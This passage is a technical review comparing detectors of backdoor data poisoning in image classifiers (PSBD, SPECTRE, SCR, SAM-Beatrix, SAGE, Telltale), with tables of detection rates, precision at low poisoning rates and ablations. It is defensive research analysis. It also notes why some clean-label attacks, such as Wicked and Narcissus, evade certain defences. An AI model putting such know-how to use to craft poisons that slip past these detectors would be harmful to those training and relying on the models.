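PSBD averaged a TPR of 97% over eight dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. It also found nearly all the Label-Consistent poisons, this time at a poisoning rate for which the target class had enough images. But it missed almost all the SIG and BAAT poisons while flagging a fifth to a quarter of the clean images. Dropout changed the predictions for SIG and BAAT poisons more than for most clean images, so a somewhat looser threshold would not help.

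One possible reason is that Label-Consistent distorts its images, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. SIG and BAAT leave the natural features usable, so the network may combine them with the trigger, and dropout can then break the combination. This would explain why the poisons behave like clean images, but not why they look even less suspicious than clean images. Yang and colleagues don't report which class the predictions moved to under dropout, which would help explain the result.

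Confusion Training and SPECTRE both found at least 97% of the SIG and BAAT poisons, so the network had evidently learned something that distinguished them from clean samples. But Confusion Training found none of the Adaptive-Blend poisons, while PSBD found 90%.

PSBD's average TPR was 55% on CIFAR-100 and 53% on Tiny ImageNet, the datasets with more classes. Clean-label attacks explain little of these low averages, because BAAT was the only one Yang and colleagues used on those datasets. PSBD failed mainly on attacks with cover samples.

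| Attack with cover samples | PSBD's TPR, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 99.0% | 56.4% | 4.3% |
| TaCT | 98.2% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 90.4% | 9.6% | 3.0% |

Poisoning rates were lower on the larger datasets, at 0.2% to 1% for these attacks on Tiny ImageNet. At 0.2%, the difference in shift ratios used to set PSBD's dropout rate would be around 0.002, too small to measure reliably with a few thousand clean images.

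Yang and colleagues gave each detector that needs clean data 30 clean images per class. PSBD therefore had only 300 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,500 in Li and colleagues' tests, which may have hurt its results there. A shortage can't explain its results on the other datasets, because it had 3,000 clean images for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger share of the training set than Li and colleagues used.

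### Precision at a poisoning rate of 1%

PSBD's result for BadNets on CIFAR-10 looks almost the same at a rate of 1% as at 10%. It found every poison in both cases, with an FPR of 11.3% in Yang and colleagues' test and 10.4% in Li and colleagues'. The value to a defender is quite different. With 500 poisons and 49,500 clean images, the precision is

$$\frac{500}{500 + 0.1131\times 49{,}500} = \frac{500}{6{,}098} \approx 8\%$$

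At a rate of 10%, it was about 52%. The next table shows the same calculation for other detectors in Yang and colleagues' BadNets test.

| Detector | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 500 | 5,598 | 8% |
| Confusion Training | 476 | 1,980 | 19% |
| SCR | 491 | 505 | 49% |
| SPECTRE, told the class and number | 474 | 25 | 95% |

SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in this test and in six others on CIFAR-10. In the remaining five, it found at least 90% of the poisons and flagged almost no clean images. Six of its seven failures were at a poisoning rate of 1%, which is expected because SCAn needs enough poisons to make a class stand out.

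### What SPECTRE gained from knowing the class and the number

SPECTRE's average TPR was 86% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on each of the other datasets. The published rates imply that Yang and colleagues removed exactly as many images as there were poisons, all from the target class. For ISSBA on CIFAR-10, for example, they correspond to removing 2,010 poisons and 489 clean images, almost exactly 2,500 in total.

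The COMBAT result doesn't fit this pattern. An FPR of 32.9% would mean that SPECTRE wrongly flagged about 15,600 clean images, several times more than the target class contains. An FPR of 3.29% would fit, so the published figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10 would then be about 0.6% instead of 3.1%.

One Tiny ImageNet class contained about 500 clean images and 1,000 BadNets poisons. SPECTRE removed 508 of the poisons and nearly all the clean images in that class. It had ranked the clean images as more suspicious than the poisons, as expected of its robust estimator when poisons are the majority.

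The same thing happened, less obviously, on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 BadNets poisons. SPECTRE's TPR of 82.8% passes the 80% standard that Yang and colleagues also use, but about 84% of the target class was poisoned, so removing 2,500 of its images at random would have found slightly more poisons. Even with the target class and the number of poisons known, SPECTRE still had trouble when most of the class was poisoned.

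### How SCR works

Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR) also works with latent vectors. It rebuilds each training image's latent vector from those of clean images in the same class and examines what is left over, whereas SPECTRE describes the natural variation of a class with one covariance matrix.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the latent vectors $h_i$ of the training images and $h^r_j$ of the clean images.
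2. For each training image, find the mixture of clean vectors from its labelled class that comes closest to it. The weights $a_{ij}$ must be non-negative and add up to 1:
$$\min_{a}\;\Big\|h_i-\sum_j a_{ij}h^r_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$
The last term discourages relying on a few clean images.
3. Subtract the mixture to get the residual $r_i = h_i-\sum_j a_{ij}h^r_j$.
4. In each class, model the residuals as two groups with the same spread, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift $u$. Estimate $u$ and the size of the second group.
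5. Compare the length of $u$ across classes. Examine a class further only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.
6. In those classes, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of $u$. Flag it if the score is unusually high compared with those of the clean images, which the defender rebuilds from one another.

For example, suppose the latent vectors of birds vary widely along a horizontal line, and the defender has clean birds at $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$. If we ignore the $\lambda$ term, any mixture of these two is on the line between them. Poisons at $(-4,3)$ and $(7,3)$ are far apart, but both leave the residual $(0,3)$. A clean but unusual bird at $(2,-3)$ leaves a residual of the same length in the opposite direction, so SCR doesn't flag it.

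The group centred on zero represents trusted images, whatever share of the class is poisoned. This should protect SCR from the reversal that affects SPECTRE. In the Tiny ImageNet test, SCR found all 1,000 BadNets poisons.

Across the 30 combinations of attack and dataset, SCR found at least 98% of the poisons. It removed nothing from the three datasets when they contained no poisons. Results were similar for three other network architectures, and using more than 30 clean images per class improved TPR only slightly.

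Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | TPR, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Subtract the mean of the clean images | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Subtract the mean of the five nearest | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Subtract the nearest clean image | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score by the length of the residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

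Removing the comparison between classes in step 5 hardly changed the TPR, but raised the FPR from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. Yang and colleagues explain that the direction $u$ is fitted to the training images, so many clean training images score higher along it than the separate clean images do. The threshold in step 6 is meant to give an error rate of 1%, but the actual rate here is evidently much higher.

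The full method has the same weakness inside the class it flags. On CIFAR-100, the target class has only about 1% of the clean images, so if SCR flagged images in no other class, its average FPR of 0.43% means it discarded about two fifths of the target class's clean images. On CIFAR-10, the loss is about a fifth. For TaCT on CIFAR-100, where the FPR was 0.98%, SCR would have removed nearly all of the target class's clean images.

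On average, this loss did modest harm to the retrained networks. After the images SCR flagged were removed, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on each dataset, compared with 60% to 94% after removing the same number of images from each class at random. Overall accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of a network trained on the original clean data. Accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 points lower than after removing only the poisons. These figures are averages, so the harm could be greater for an attack such as TaCT.

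SCR's lead over the other detectors needs independent confirmation, because Yang and colleagues chose the attacks, the attack strength and the number of clean images. They also left out STRIP, Spectral Signatures and SCP, so their results don't show how PSBD compares with those methods at low poisoning rates. SCR assumes a single target class, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

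### Other attempts at clean-label poisons

Yang and colleagues also tested SAM-Beatrix, a 2026 method in which the defender trains the network with sharpness-aware minimisation. This training looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and is meant to strengthen the activations associated with a backdoor. Beatrix, an earlier detector, then compares the correlations between an image's activations with those found in clean images.

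The special training helped little against the clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Plain Beatrix found 90% to 100% of those poisons, while SAM-Beatrix found 91% to 100% for three of the attacks but only 75% for Label-Consistent. The training helped more on the other two datasets, raising the average TPR from 37% to 69% on CIFAR-100 and from 54% to 78% on Tiny ImageNet. SAM-Beatrix's FPR was about 5% in every test, so at a poisoning rate of 1% its precision can't exceed about 17%.

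In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested the Wicked and Narcissus clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The Wicked attacks use familiar triggers but select the target-class images that contribute most to the attack. Narcissus optimises the trigger to push images strongly towards the target class. Each attack poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the training set. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

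| Attack | No defence | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 34% |

In Yang and colleagues' tests at the same poisoning rate, Confusion Training and SPECTRE found over 99% of the ordinary SIG poisons, although SPECTRE had extra information in those tests. Against Wicked-SIG, both left a working backdoor. Which images the attacker poisons may therefore matter as much as the trigger, and a good result on SIG is little evidence that a defence would stop a more careful attacker.

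SAGE lowers the success rate further because it starts with confirmed poisons. The defender supplies 22 images from the training set, two known to be poisoned and 20 known to be clean. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22, and SAGE removes the image if the two poisons account for at least half of the total similarity weight. The two poisons may be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that keep their original labels.

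The evidence on Narcissus is contradictory. On Lin and colleagues' balanced dataset, Confusion Training found only 22% of the Narcissus poisons and STRIP found none. In Han and colleagues' table, Confusion Training reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 10% but also lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

In the 2025 paper *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues agree with Lin and colleagues that Confusion Training fails against Narcissus. The paper's first author also led the work on STRIP. They propose Telltale, which records each training image's loss throughout training. The loss curves of clean and poisoned images overlap heavily, so Telltale keeps only the part after the network has converged and converts it into a frequency spectrum, where the two kinds of image differ more. A clustering algorithm then treats images outside the dense clusters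 as poisons.

Telltale needs no clean images and no estimate of the poisoning rate. Gao and colleagues report that in every test, including those with Narcissus, it found at least 95.5% of the poisons with an FPR of at most 0.61%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, those limits would give a precision of about 61%, far above PSBD's 8% for BadNets. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues included Telltale in their comparisons.
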